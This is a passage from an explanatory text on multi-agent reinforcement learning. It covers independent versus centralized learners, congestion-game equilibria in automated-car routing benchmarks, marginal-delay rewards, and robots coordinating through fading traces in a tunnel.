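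Lenient learning tries to avoid both problems by having an agent ignore most bad results at first, while its partners still act arbitrarily, and fewer of them as it gains experience with an action. The agent ends up learning from average rewards, as an ordinary learner does. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that lenient learners have found better policies than hysteretic ones in small games with random rewards. The designer still has to choose how quickly to reduce the leniency. If it drops before the partner has learned to cooperate, the original problem can return.

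These methods all help an independent learner cope with not knowing whether a bad result was due to chance or to its partner's choice. If partners reported their actions after each round, a learner could keep a separate average for every cell of the table. It would then know which cell was best, but would still need its partner to choose that cell at the same time. An announcement before each round would solve this too, provided the players already shared a code and kept their word.

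### Which tasks suit independent learners

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compares independent versions of deep Q-learning and PPO with several methods that use centralized training.

| Task | What an agent sees | Shared network | Result for independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, two players on one team | Everything | Yes | Q-learning beat QMIX but not MAPPO |
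| Two agents, each seeking a landmark only the other knows | Part of the situation | Yes | Q-learning matched central methods if it had memory |
| Pong, one player against another | Everything | Yes | Q-learning won more than half its games |
| Three predators chasing a faster prey | Everything | No | The predators failed to learn to cooperate |

In Space Invaders, the players cannot block each other, and each can help the team by shooting as many aliens as possible. A Pong player can do well by watching the ball, whatever its opponent's strategy. The predators need each other more because none can catch the prey by chasing it directly, but predators trained with MAPPO learned to trap it.

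The predators were also the only team whose independent learners did not share a network, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of learning separately from the difficulty of the task. Lee and colleagues used default settings for every algorithm, and tuning might have changed their ranking.

Independent learners can also do worse when useful information is far away. In *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each charging station decides whether to accept an electric car. A busy station may turn a car away because it has no information about free spaces at other stations. Stations trained with IQL accepted 21.6 percentage points fewer cars than stations trained with QMIX. QMIX does not give stations messages during operation, so its advantage came from training. The comparison does not test whether messages about free spaces might improve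 the results further.

Yu and colleagues' results show a similar weakness in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to infer what they hold from what others do. With two players, IPPO scored an average of 24.0 and MAPPO 23.9. With five, IPPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0.

### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

A policy that works well with its training partners may depend on how those partners behave. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested this with two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help find them. Each IPPO agent had its own network, so these agents were closer to true independent learners than those in the StarCraft studies. A second group trained with partners that switched between three learning algorithms. For the test, they replaced one team member with a policy trained with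 a fourth algorithm.

| Training | Reward with training partners | Reward with an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO, separate networks | 125 | 129 |
| Changing partners | 153 | 175 |
| PPO, one network per role | −4 | 6 |

IPPO agents did about as well with the newcomer as with their usual partners. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that learning alongside partners who keep changing stops an agent from relying on their habits. The agents that shared a network with others in the same role never learned the task, so their low scores are weak evidence of how they would adapt.

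LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO matched training with changing partners, because the difference between rewards of 129 and 175 was not statistically significant. But rewards varied widely, with standard deviations of 154 and 180, so a small test could easily miss a real difference. With about 110 independent test games per method, a gap of this size would normally be significant. Training with changing partners also took three times as many steps in total.

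The newcomer did not have to learn a code, either. When an observer spots a target, the simulator automatically shows it to nearby drones, whichever algorithm trained them. The agents therefore avoid the problem Bullard and colleagues found with separately learned codes.

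## Cars that choose routes at different departure times

Commuters in a town share roads but leave home at different times, so each chooses a route before later drivers choose theirs. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) built the Urban Routing Benchmark (*URB*) to test how well automated cars learn to choose routes. It covers the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and 28 areas around Paris. Every driver has a fixed origin, destination and departure time, and picks one of four routes. Each training episode is one morning's commute, which the traffic simulator SUMO models car by car.

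### What a departing car can know

The cars choose in order of departure. Before an automated car chooses, it receives the routes of all the cars that have already left that morning. It cannot usefully ask later cars for their routes, because they have not decided yet and their decisions may depend on the route it chooses.

The information a car receives may also be out of date by the time it reaches the congestion. Suppose the car leaves at 8:00 and needs ten minutes to reach a bridge. A jam on the bridge at 8:00 may have cleared by 8:10, while cars that left nearby streets at 8:05 may have caused a new one. Cars that leave later can also delay a car already on the road. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated a junction where traffic on a short road must give way to traffic on a longer one, in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement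 learning*. In one example, a car that left later delayed a car on the short road by 9.6 seconds.

A car that can change its route on the way depends less on the information it received at departure. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games* (Shou, Chen and colleagues, 2022), drivers choose again at every junction, whereas cars in the Urban Routing Benchmark choose only once per trip. The paper's learning method also accounts for how much traffic is on the road a driver has just entered.

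### Ten drivers and two routes

Suppose ten drivers choose between two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it, and route B takes 8 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it. If six drivers take A and four take B, A takes 11 minutes and B takes 12. A driver who moves from B to A still needs 12 minutes, and one who moves from A to B needs 13. Nobody can save time by switching alone, so the split is a Nash equilibrium. A split of seven and three is also an equilibrium, with 12 minutes on A and 11 on B. The drivers' total travel time is 114 minutes with the six-four split, the lowest possible, and 117 with the seven-three split.

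This is a congestion game, in which the cost of using a road depends only on how many others use it. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts, Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. His proof uses a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as the travel time of any driver who switches. With n_A drivers on A and n_B on B, the potential is

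Φ = [6 + 7 + … + (5 + n_A)] + [9 + 10 + … + (8 + n_B)]

If all ten drivers start on B, Φ is 135. The first to move to A needs 6 minutes instead of 18, so Φ falls by 12. The next five save 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 minutes, which brings Φ down to 93. A seventh would save nothing, so the drivers stop with six on A and four on B. If all ten start on A instead, three move to B and the drivers stop with seven on A and three on B, where Φ is also 93.

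Every switch that saves its driver time lowers Φ, and there are finitely many ways to divide the drivers among the routes. If drivers make such switches one at a time, they must therefore reach an equilibrium, though not always the best one. They don't need to exchange messages or know that Φ exists.

### What later drivers could usefully report

Here, departure order alone can produce an equilibrium on the first day. Suppose the drivers leave one after another and each takes the route that would be quicker if nobody else followed. The first three take A, and the rest choose routes that make the final split six-four or seven-three, depending on how they break ties.

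This stops working if the last three drivers can use only A. Five of the first seven still take A and two take B, so the final split is eight-two. A then takes 13 minutes, and a driver on A could have finished in 11 by taking B. But if the same thing happens every morning, one of the early drivers can learn from previous days to take B, which gives the seven-three split without a message from the later drivers.

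Experience is a poor substitute for communication when the later drivers' plans change from day to day. Suppose the last three drivers all take A on half of all mornings and all take B on the others. The best fixed plan for the first seven is to send four to A, and the ten drivers then spend a total of 118.5 minutes on average. If the last three announced their route before anyone left, the others could arrange a six-four split every day and reduce the total to 114, saving the group 4.5 minutes a day. In the Urban Routing Benchmark, the same drivers make the same trips every morning, so later drivers have little new to report. They would have more to report in real towns, where commuters change jobs and homes.

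### When everyone reacts at once

The potential argument works only if drivers switch one at a time. Suppose five drivers are on each route, so that A takes 10 minutes and B takes 13. If all ten hear that A is faster and choose it, A takes 15 minutes. If they all switch to B the next day because they hear it is empty, B takes 18. If the group keeps alternating, trips average 16.5 minutes, compared with 11.4 when six drivers take A and four take B. The group would have reached that split immediately if only one of the five drivers on B had switched to A after the first report.

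Traffic simulations produce the same swings. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes them in a program that repeatedly moved some trips to the fastest route. The program distorted each driver's view of travel times by up to 30% so that drivers wouldn't all make the same choice, but the swings still occurred. The remedy was to move fewer trips at a time. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers could leave a freeway with a stalled car on it and take a bypass. Whenever congestion led drivers who followed current travel times to take the bypass, traffic began to swing between the two roads. Each swing lasted about 1,000 seconds, mostly because the queue near the stalled car took that long to clear.

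More information can make traffic worse if everyone receives the same late report and acts on it. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) finds that averaging travel times over a longer period, or withholding them from some drivers, can help.

### Guarantees for learners that take small steps

Learners can all adjust at the same time without overshooting if they change their policies gradually. Let each of the ten drivers take A with probability p. A driver then expects to need 6 + 9p minutes on A and 18 − 9p minutes on B. If every driver shifts p in proportion to the difference, with learning rate η, then

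p ← p + η (12 − 18p)

The routes are equally fast on average when each driver takes A with probability p = ⅔. Each update multiplies p − ⅔ by 1 − 18η. With η = 0.05, a tenth of the gap remains after one update. With η = 0.12, each update moves p past ⅔ and makes the gap 16% larger, until the drivers alternate between all taking A and each taking it with probability 0.28.

At p = ⅔ the drivers average 12 minutes, because their random choices sometimes crowd one route. Drivers who learn separately can do better. A driver who takes A slightly more often than the others finds it slightly emptier than they do, and so learns to take it even more often. These small differences grow until each driver has a regular route. Drivers who share one network and receive identical observations can't split up this way.

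Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea of a potential to games that unfold over many steps. Let Vᵢ be agent i's expected total reward, πᵢ its policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of all the others. A game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ satisfies

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

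for every agent and every change of policy. Here Φ rises when an agent's reward rises. The equation implies that a small change in an agent's policy has the same effect on its own reward as on Φ. If all agents follow their own gradients at the same time, they are therefore climbing Φ together, without exchanging anything. Leonardos and colleagues proved that such agents reach an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, under these conditions:

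- The game has a potential Φ and finitely many states and actions.
- Every agent sees the full state and uses the same gradient method.
- The starting states are varied enough for the agents to learn about every state they might reach.
- The learning rate is small. For n agents with at most A_max actions each, the theorem uses η = (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA_max), where γ is the discount.

The number of updates grows as 1/ε² if agents know their exact gradients, and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from play. The theorem guarantees only that the agents will be near an equilibrium at some point during training, and the equilibrium may be a poor one.

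The learning rate in the theorem is very conservative. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that chose among four places and were penalized if more than half of them chose the same one. The theorem called for a rate of about 0.00000002. The agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs at 0.0001, a rate thousands of times higher, but did not do so consistently at 0.001. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, examined a learning rule that repeatedly multiplies the weight of each option by a factor that depends on its cost. As *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) explains, two agents using this rule on two roads can cycle forever or behave chaotically if their learning rate is too high.

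Later proofs relax some of the conditions. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that the policies themselves converge under a related method with a small fixed learning rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of updates to the order of 1/ε for agents that can evaluate their policies exactly and whose best action is better than the next best by a clear margin.

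Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, no longer require agents to see the full state. Each agent sees only its own observations and actions, and bases its choices on the recent ones. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead assume that old information soon stops mattering and that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. The second assumption fails whenever one car delays another.

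*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies the setting closest to learning on the road. Players see the state and their own costs, update after every step, and never restart. The potential may be wrong by up to α. Over T steps, the average amount a player could gain by switching shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−2/15), down to a floor set by α and other approximation errors. Halving the shrinking part of this bound takes about 180 times as many steps. The paper applies the result to congestion games in which each road's condition changes independently of the others.

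No theorem here covers a simulated town, where queues spill from one road into the next and a car's delay depends on which cars arrive when, as well as on how many use the road. At the junction with the give-way rule, a car on the priority road can delay one on the short road without being delayed in return. Leonardos and colleagues also show that a game can stop being a potential game when actions influence what happens next. In their example, two agents receive fixed rewards that depend only on the current state. One prefers state 0, the other prefers state 1, and the state changes whenever their actions differ. Each state is a potential game on its own, but in the whole game one agent always wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ.

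### Three towns

Akman and colleagues tested four algorithms in St. Arnoult and Provins, two small French towns, and in Ingolstadt. Simulated human drivers commuted for 200 days, then 40% of them switched to automated cars. The other drivers kept their habits while the cars trained for 6,000 days, more than 16 years of daily commuting. A 100-day test followed. The table gives the automated cars' average travel time in minutes, from the best of three runs. The human figure is the average for all drivers before the switch.

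| How the cars choose | St. Arnoult (222 drivers) | Provins (523) | Ingolstadt (1,035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| At random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Always the fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |

QMIX was the only learning algorithm to beat the human average, and it did so only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs. Training it for 20,000 days did not help. In Provins it did worse than random choice. The rule in the last row, which ignores traffic, beat all four algorithms in every town.

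Even QMIX's win is doubtful, because the benchmark compares the automated cars with everyone who drove before the switch, not with the drivers they replaced. If those drivers already had slightly shorter trips than average, a lead of 0.03 minutes, about two seconds, would not show an improvement. The average trip time for the whole town rose from 3.15 to 3.20 minutes.

Training on real streets would also delay drivers. In Ingolstadt, the average trip took 1.2 to 1.8 minutes longer during training than before the switch. Training in a simulator avoids these delays but is slow, and QMIX needed about 152 hours for one run there.

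These results provide little evidence about whether cars should communicate, because none of the methods sent messages, though all the automated cars received a free and accurate list of earlier choices. The results also don't allow a clean comparison of independent and centralised training, because IQL and IPPO rewarded each car based on its own travel time, while MAPPO and QMIX used the whole fleet's. IPPO beat both IQL and MAPPO in all three towns. Its advantage over IQL fits its record of stable learning in StarCraft.

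The simulated humans are independent learners too. Each keeps an estimate of the travel time on every route, starting with the time on empty roads, and picks the route with the lowest estimate. After a trip, the new estimate for that route is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the time the trip took. This is Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.2, without a neural network or random exploration. The drivers send no messages and do not see earlier choices. In Ingolstadt, this method produced the best time in the table after only 200 days.

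### Why many cars learn worse than one

A smaller experiment in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) shows how simultaneous learning causes trouble. It simulated 22 drivers at the junction with the give-way rule. The best outcome is for everyone to take the short road, because then no one has to wait for priority traffic. Everyone taking the longer road is also an equilibrium, because a lone car on the short road would have to give way to all the others.

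When one automated car joined human drivers who had settled on a road, every algorithm quickly learned to follow them. When ten cars learned at once, only IPPO and MAPPO found the best outcome within 8,000 days, and IQL was among those that failed. Some algorithms had trouble with even four cars. The likely reason, as in the climbing game, is that other agents' exploration makes the better choice look worse. While the cars are still experimenting, some take the priority road and delay those on the short one.

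Psarou and colleagues found that centralised training sometimes sped up learning. But it requires travellers to reveal their destinations, and measures of airtime or computation don't include this loss of privacy.

Independent learners have done better in other simulations. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, a third of whom switched to cars that used deep Q-learning. Each car observed only the recent choices of drivers making the same trip and did not communicate with other cars. The cars cut their travel times by up to 5%.

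Independent learners have also succeeded in Ingolstadt. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) trained automated cars there for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. The cars received an estimate of each route's travel time, based on earlier cars making the same trip. When 40% of cars were automated and each was rewarded only for its own speed, their trips took 3.7% less time than those of the human drivers they had replaced. The benchmark's poor results for IQL and IPPO therefore reflect those algorithms and settings, not a general limit on independent learning in Ingolstadt.

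### Charging cars for the delay they cause

The cars' gain in Ingolstadt came partly at others' expense, as the remaining human drivers needed 1.7% more time than before. Psarou and colleagues tried to reduce this harm by changing the reward. Let eᵢ be car i's travel time and mᵢ its marginal cost, the total time it adds to everyone else's trips. The car's reward is

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β mᵢ

The weight β sets how heavily the car weighs its effect on other drivers. To find mᵢ, the researchers rerun the morning without car i, keep all other routes the same, and add up how much time the other drivers save.

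In the ten-driver example, each driver on a route with n users delays the other n − 1 by a minute each. At the seven-three split, a driver on A counts 12 minutes plus 6β for the delay to others, but would count only 12 plus 3β after switching to B. Any positive β makes a driver switch, and if β is below 2, the better six-four split is the only equilibrium. If β is above 2, another driver leaves A, although moving takes that driver two minutes longer and saves the others only one minute in total. The drivers then end up at five-five and travel for a total of 115 minutes instead of 114.

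In October 2025, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues tested a version of this reward at the junction with the give-way rule, where ten of 22 drivers had switched to automated cars. After training with selfish rewards, the automated cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds and the human drivers 64 to 70, depending on the algorithm. When each car's reward also counted the delay it caused to other automated cars, the averages fell to about 57 seconds for the automated cars and about 51 for the human drivers. One of the three algorithms was independent deep Q-learning, which had done badly with selfish rewards.

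The new reward did not change the equilibrium at this junction, so the cars learned to reach the same outcome faster. The proof assumes that whatever saves one car time also helps the others. This is true at the junction, where every car benefits if they all take the short road, but not on most congested roads.

The evidence from St. Arnoult is much weaker. Ten automated cars trained there for 300 days alongside about 100 human drivers. Counting the delay to all drivers reduced the ten cars' combined travel time from 1,855 to 1,848 seconds, and six of them became faster. But one car saved 7.1 seconds, almost the entire gain. Total travel time for all drivers fell by about 5 seconds out of 27,494.

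The October 2026 experiment in Ingolstadt was larger. The table shows how much travel times fell compared with the period before automated cars arrived. A negative number means trips took longer.

| Reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | −1.66% | 3.74% | 0.50% |
| Delay to others included, β = 0.1 | −1.06% | 3.79% | 0.88% |
| The same, for the 40% of cars with most influence | −1.25% | 3.78% | 0.76% |

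The reward removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. The automated cars gained an extra 0.05 percentage points, but this is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that they lost nothing. Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but reduced the cars' gain by 1.3 points, leaving the city as a whole slightly worse off than with selfish cars. As with the ten drivers, giving too much weight to others can waste time overall.

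The cars still learn separately and send no messages, but someone has to calculate their rewards. A car cannot observe how the morning would have gone without it, so the calculation requires every driver's route and travel time. For about 414 cars over 10,000 days, this takes 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced that to about 2.5 million by giving the new reward only to the 40% of cars whose choices most affected total travel time. Outside a simulator, a city could charge a toll on each road equal to the delay that one more car would cause. Each car would then need to receive only one number per road, like the price that the buildings used to share a power grid.

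Cars whose reward counts others' delay can do worse than cars whose reward does not. When only the most influential 10% of cars in Ingolstadt had this reward, they were 0.2% slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the selfish cars were 4.2% faster. Passengers in the slower cars would have a reason to switch the reward off, just as individually rewarded language models did better by withholding their numbers.

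## Robots that leave traces in a narrow tunnel

Robots working in a narrow tunnel can block each other and stop completely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), Aina and Ha tried to prevent such jams without messages. Their simulated robots carry pellets out of a tunnel and leave fading traces, which other robots read later. This is a form of stigmergy modelled on the scent trails of ants.

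### The digging task

The robots move on a grid with a home area at one end, pellets at the other, and a narrow tunnel between them. At each step, a robot moves north, south, east or west, or stops. If it tries to enter an occupied cell, it stays stuck until it chooses a free one. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, and the goal is to deliver as many pellets as possible.

Each robot is an independent Q-learner with its own neural network and experience. Its inputs are its position, direction, last action and number of collisions, its distance from home and from the pellets, and its stage of work, such as digging or going home. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each step towards its current goal, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for delivering one. Collisions carry a penalty of 0.4 only for robots without a pellet, which encourages them to give way. In the full method, every robot on the team receives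 the reward when any of them picks up or delivers a pellet.

### Traces that fade

When a robot enters a cell, the simulator records its stage of work, its action and whether it is carrying a pellet. The record also includes a number that shows how recently and how often robots have used the cell:

new trace = (1 − a) × old trace + b

Here a is the rate at which a trace fades, and b is the amount a robot adds by occupying the cell. If a is 0.1, a trace that no robot refreshes halves in about 6.6 steps and falls to 12% of its original strength after 20.

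Suppose an empty robot enters the tunnel at step 100, and a second robot reaches the entrance at step 107. The second robot finds a trace left by a robot without a pellet, now at 48% of its original strength. It can learn to treat this as a sign that a loaded robot will soon be coming back. The first robot did not need to know that another would follow, and any number of later robots can read the same trace. Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Stigmergic optimal transport*, describe such an environment as a memory that links actions across space and time. The prisoners' lamp was also a memory of this kind, but it could store only one bit.

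The robots in the tunnel have an easier task than the prisoners because they don't have to invent a code. The simulator writes every trace automatically in a format that Aina and Ha chose, so a robot only has to learn how to respond. However, it can't decide to leave a warning. *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) gives agents more control over their traces. These agents learn where to move while laying pheromone, aiming to guide simulated ants into trails.

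A robot reads only the traces in nearby cells, so its network needs the same number of inputs whether the team has two members or eight.

### Training newcomers one at a time

For larger teams, Aina and Ha add robots gradually:

1. Two robots learn together from scratch.
2. Training then fixes their policies.
3. A third robot learns from scratch while working alongside them.
4. Training fixes the third robot's policy too, and a fourth begins to learn.

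This removes much of the non-stationarity, because a newcomer's partners keep the same policies while it learns. Only the first two robots have to learn alongside a partner that is also changing. The newcomer still sees only part of the tunnel.

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where taking turns makes the difference between success and failure. Three agents measure an unknown number with some error. Each multiplies its measurement by a factor K, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. The best factor for agent 1 depends on the other two:

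K₁ = (3 − K₂ − K₃) / 1.5

The same rule holds for the others, and the team does best when all three factors are about 0.86. If the factors all start at 0 and change at the same time, they jump to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, and the swings keep growing. If they change one at a time, they are 2, 0.67 and 0.22 after the first round and 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45 after the second, and they continue towards 0.86.

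Nekoei and colleagues prove that the team's performance always converges if rewards are bounded and each agent finds its best response during its turn. This is because no turn can lower the team's performance, and bounded rewards limit how high it can rise. But the agents may get stuck where they can improve only by changing together, as with the payoff of 7 in the climbing game. Taking turns is also slow. In most of their 12 test tasks, Nekoei and colleagues got better results by letting one agent learn quickly while the others learned slowly.

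The proof does not cover the tunnel schedule because it assumes that agents take repeated turns. Each robot in the tunnel learns only once, so the first two never adapt to the six that may join them.

### Results for one to eight robots

Aina and Ha compared their full method, S-MADRL, with six others. The table gives the number of pellets each team delivered per episode. A2C adjusts a policy directly, as IPPO does, but without clipping. MA-DQN and MA-A2C are versions of Q-learning and A2C that learn about the team's joint actions.

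| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MADRL | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| Independent Q-learning | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| Independent A2C | 53 | 69 | 79 | 49 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| MADDPG | 33 | 33 | 17 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MA-A2C | 52 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
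| MA-DQN | 32 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With two robots, MAPPO delivered the most pellets, 99 against 87 for S-MADRL. With eight robots, S-MADRL delivered 110, independent Q-learning 35 and MAPPO 2.

However, adding robots beyond four did not raise S-MADRL's total, which peaked at 115 pellets and then stayed about level. Its main achievement was to keep the extra robots from blocking the others. Running only three of eight robots with independent Q-learning would deliver 99 pellets, 90% of what S-MADRL delivers with all eight. With each method at its best team size, S-MADRL delivers 16% more pellets (115 versus 99).

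The tunnel may not be the only cause of MAPPO's collapse. MAPPO coordinated 27 units in StarCraft, where its results depended heavily on how researchers implemented it. The table does not show how much any method's results varied between training runs.

### Robots that stay at home

Robots trained with traces learned to space themselves out before the tunnel and give way to each other inside it. They formed two streams, with empty robots going in and loaded ones coming out. With MAPPO and the methods that learned about joint actions, it was more common for only two robots to work at a time while the rest waited, which caused a bottleneck near home.

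Teams of three shared the work equally, but in teams of four and five, some robots did much more than others, especially with the training schedule. In one team of five, two robots stayed idle while the others fetched pellets. Shared rewards make this possible, because an idle robot still earns something when a teammate delivers a pellet. The training schedule probably encourages it too, because a newcomer cannot change how the earlier robots behave, so when the tunnel is already busy, its best response may be to stay out.

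Physical robots have developed a similar division of labour without messages or traces. Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, put a small group of robots in a real tunnel that got longer as they dug. Each robot kept a probability P of entering the tunnel on its next trip, starting at 1. After a successful trip, it raised P by

η (ΔL / (L₀ + ΔL))²

After an unsuccessful trip, it lowered P by the same amount. L₀ is the tunnel's original length, ΔL is how much the robot estimates it has grown, and η sets the size of the changes. The original tunnel was one body length long, so the fraction after η was 0.25 when the tunnel was two body lengths long and 0.81 when it was ten. One failure therefore lowered P much more in a long tunnel, where jams tend to last longer. A robot that decided not to enter rested for a minute, then raised P slightly so that it would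 eventually try again.

A robot that collided with another could also turn back. The probability of turning back started at 0.6 and fell as the tunnel grew, because a robot deep in a long tunnel wastes more time by returning without a pellet.

In three three-hour trials, these robots excavated more than either robots that never gave up or robots that always entered but turned back after 80% of collisions. They spent about 5% of their time in contact with each other, compared with more than 15% for the other two groups. The work also became less evenly divided among them. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every robot does the same amount and approaches 1 when one robot does everything, was about 0.3, compared with 0.06 for the robots that always entered.

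Robots can therefore learn from their own successes and failures to stay out of a crowded tunnel. But Aina and colleagues designed the learning rule for this task, using simulations to find out how behaviour should change with the tunnel's length. The Q-learners, by contrast, had to discover for themselves when to stay idle.

### Traces or training schedule?

A separate experiment with one to five robots helps to divide S-MADRL's gain between its parts. Aina and Ha started with independent Q-learning and added one feature at a time:

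- **Individual rewards only:** The robots did well in teams of one or two but failed to learn reliably in larger teams.
- **Team rewards:** The same problem remained, and teams of four often got stuck in the tunnel.
- **Team rewards and traces:** Teams of three and four did better, but teams of five could still jam.
- **Team rewards, traces and the training schedule:** Teams of four and five improved further.

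Traces therefore helped most with three and four robots, and the schedule was needed with five. But no team used the schedule without traces, so the experiment cannot show whether the schedule alone would have been enough. The schedule could plausibly achieve a lot without traces. If the older robots' policies are fixed and a newcomer can wait out of the way, adding it should not make the team do worse. This alone could explain why S-MADRL's total stayed level from four robots to eight.

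The two sets of results also conflict on independent Q-learning. It had trouble with three robots in the separate experiment, but its best result in the main comparison was 99 pellets delivered, also with three robots. Aina and Ha report success with up to five robots in deterministic environments and up to eight in environments with some randomness. If the main comparison had more randomness than the separate experiment, random movements may have helped its robots escape jams.

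Aina and Ha also include the tunnel's density in the map, which is the number of robots inside divided by the tunnel's length. They call this a key driver of the method's success. Four robots in a tunnel ten cells long give a density of 0.4, wherever they are. A robot at home can use this number to decide whether to enter, but cannot calculate it from a few nearby cells, so something has to count the robots and pass on the result. The experiment does not separate the effect of density from that of the fading traces.

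No team in either experiment could send explicit messages, so the results do not show that traces work better than messages. *DReAM* (2018) compares the two more directly, using nine simulated robots that follow hand-written rules to agree on a direction of travel. In one version, robots within range interact directly, and in the other they mark their locations with their direction and the time. The two versions took about the same time on small maps, but the version with traces was slower on larger ones because the robots first had to fill the map with information.

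### Adding short messages to traces

In an earlier study, *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) tested traces both with and without messages. They trained agents on a 28×28 grid to arrange themselves into the shape of a digit. An agent inside the shape leaves a trace that attracts others. Each agent chooses a nearby trace as its target and is more likely to choose one that is stronger or closer. It earns a reward for moving towards the target.

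In the full version, neighbouring agents also exchange a priority number. An agent may move only if it has the highest priority among its neighbours, which prevents conflicts over the same space. The table gives the share of agents that ended up inside the shape.

| Version | Digit 1 (65 agents) | Digit 4 (119) | Digit 2 (161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces or messages | 33.9% | 46.7% | 37.9% |
| Traces only | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.9% |
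| Traces and priority messages | 96.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Traces made the larger difference, but messages added another 12 to 16 percentage points. On three other digits, the share fell from about 96% to between 86% and 89% when trained agents were prevented from exchanging priorities. Agents can use traces to find the right area and short messages to decide which of two neighbours moves first.

The benefit of the traces is less certain, because using them also changed the rewards. Agents with traces earned a reward whenever they got closer to a target. Agents without them earned nothing until they reached the shape, so they had much less feedback to learn from. Despite the method's name, the agents were not fully independent learners, because a central program averaged their training updates and sent them all the same new network weights.

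### Who keeps the map?

In a simulator, all robots can read and write one map without delay, but real robots need some way to share it. Xu and colleagues suggest storing the map in one place or dividing it among several agents. Either way, the other agents have to communicate with whatever stores it. Aina and Ha suggest projected codes, radio tags in the environment, or synchronised servers that combine the robots' observations. Robots would need a working connection to the servers, even though Aina and Ha recommend the method for places with unreliable communications.

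Robots can also keep the map themselves. *ROS and Buzz* (2017) describes a system in which each robot holds a copy of a shared table. When a robot changes an entry, it raises the entry's version number and broadcasts the change. Neighbours with an older version update their copies and rebroadcast the change. This is called virtual stigmergy, but the robots now have to send every trace by radio. If eight robots each change one cell per step and every copy must stay current, each change must reach the seven other robots. That takes 56 deliveries per step, as many as if the robots had broadcast their positions.

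Such a table can still be worth the messages it requires. Soma, Vardharajan and colleagues (2023), in *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms*, simulated up to 150 robots that had to agree on the better of two sites. Robots with a shared table always agreed on the better site within the time limit. Robots that broadcast their opinions only to those nearby never reached agreement in teams of 150 with a radio range of 0.8 metres or less, because crowds kept them from moving around to spread information. With the table, information could pass from robot to robot even when they were stuck. But robots sometimes tried to change the same entry at once, and a longer radio range did more harm than good in large teams.

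### Traces on a real floor

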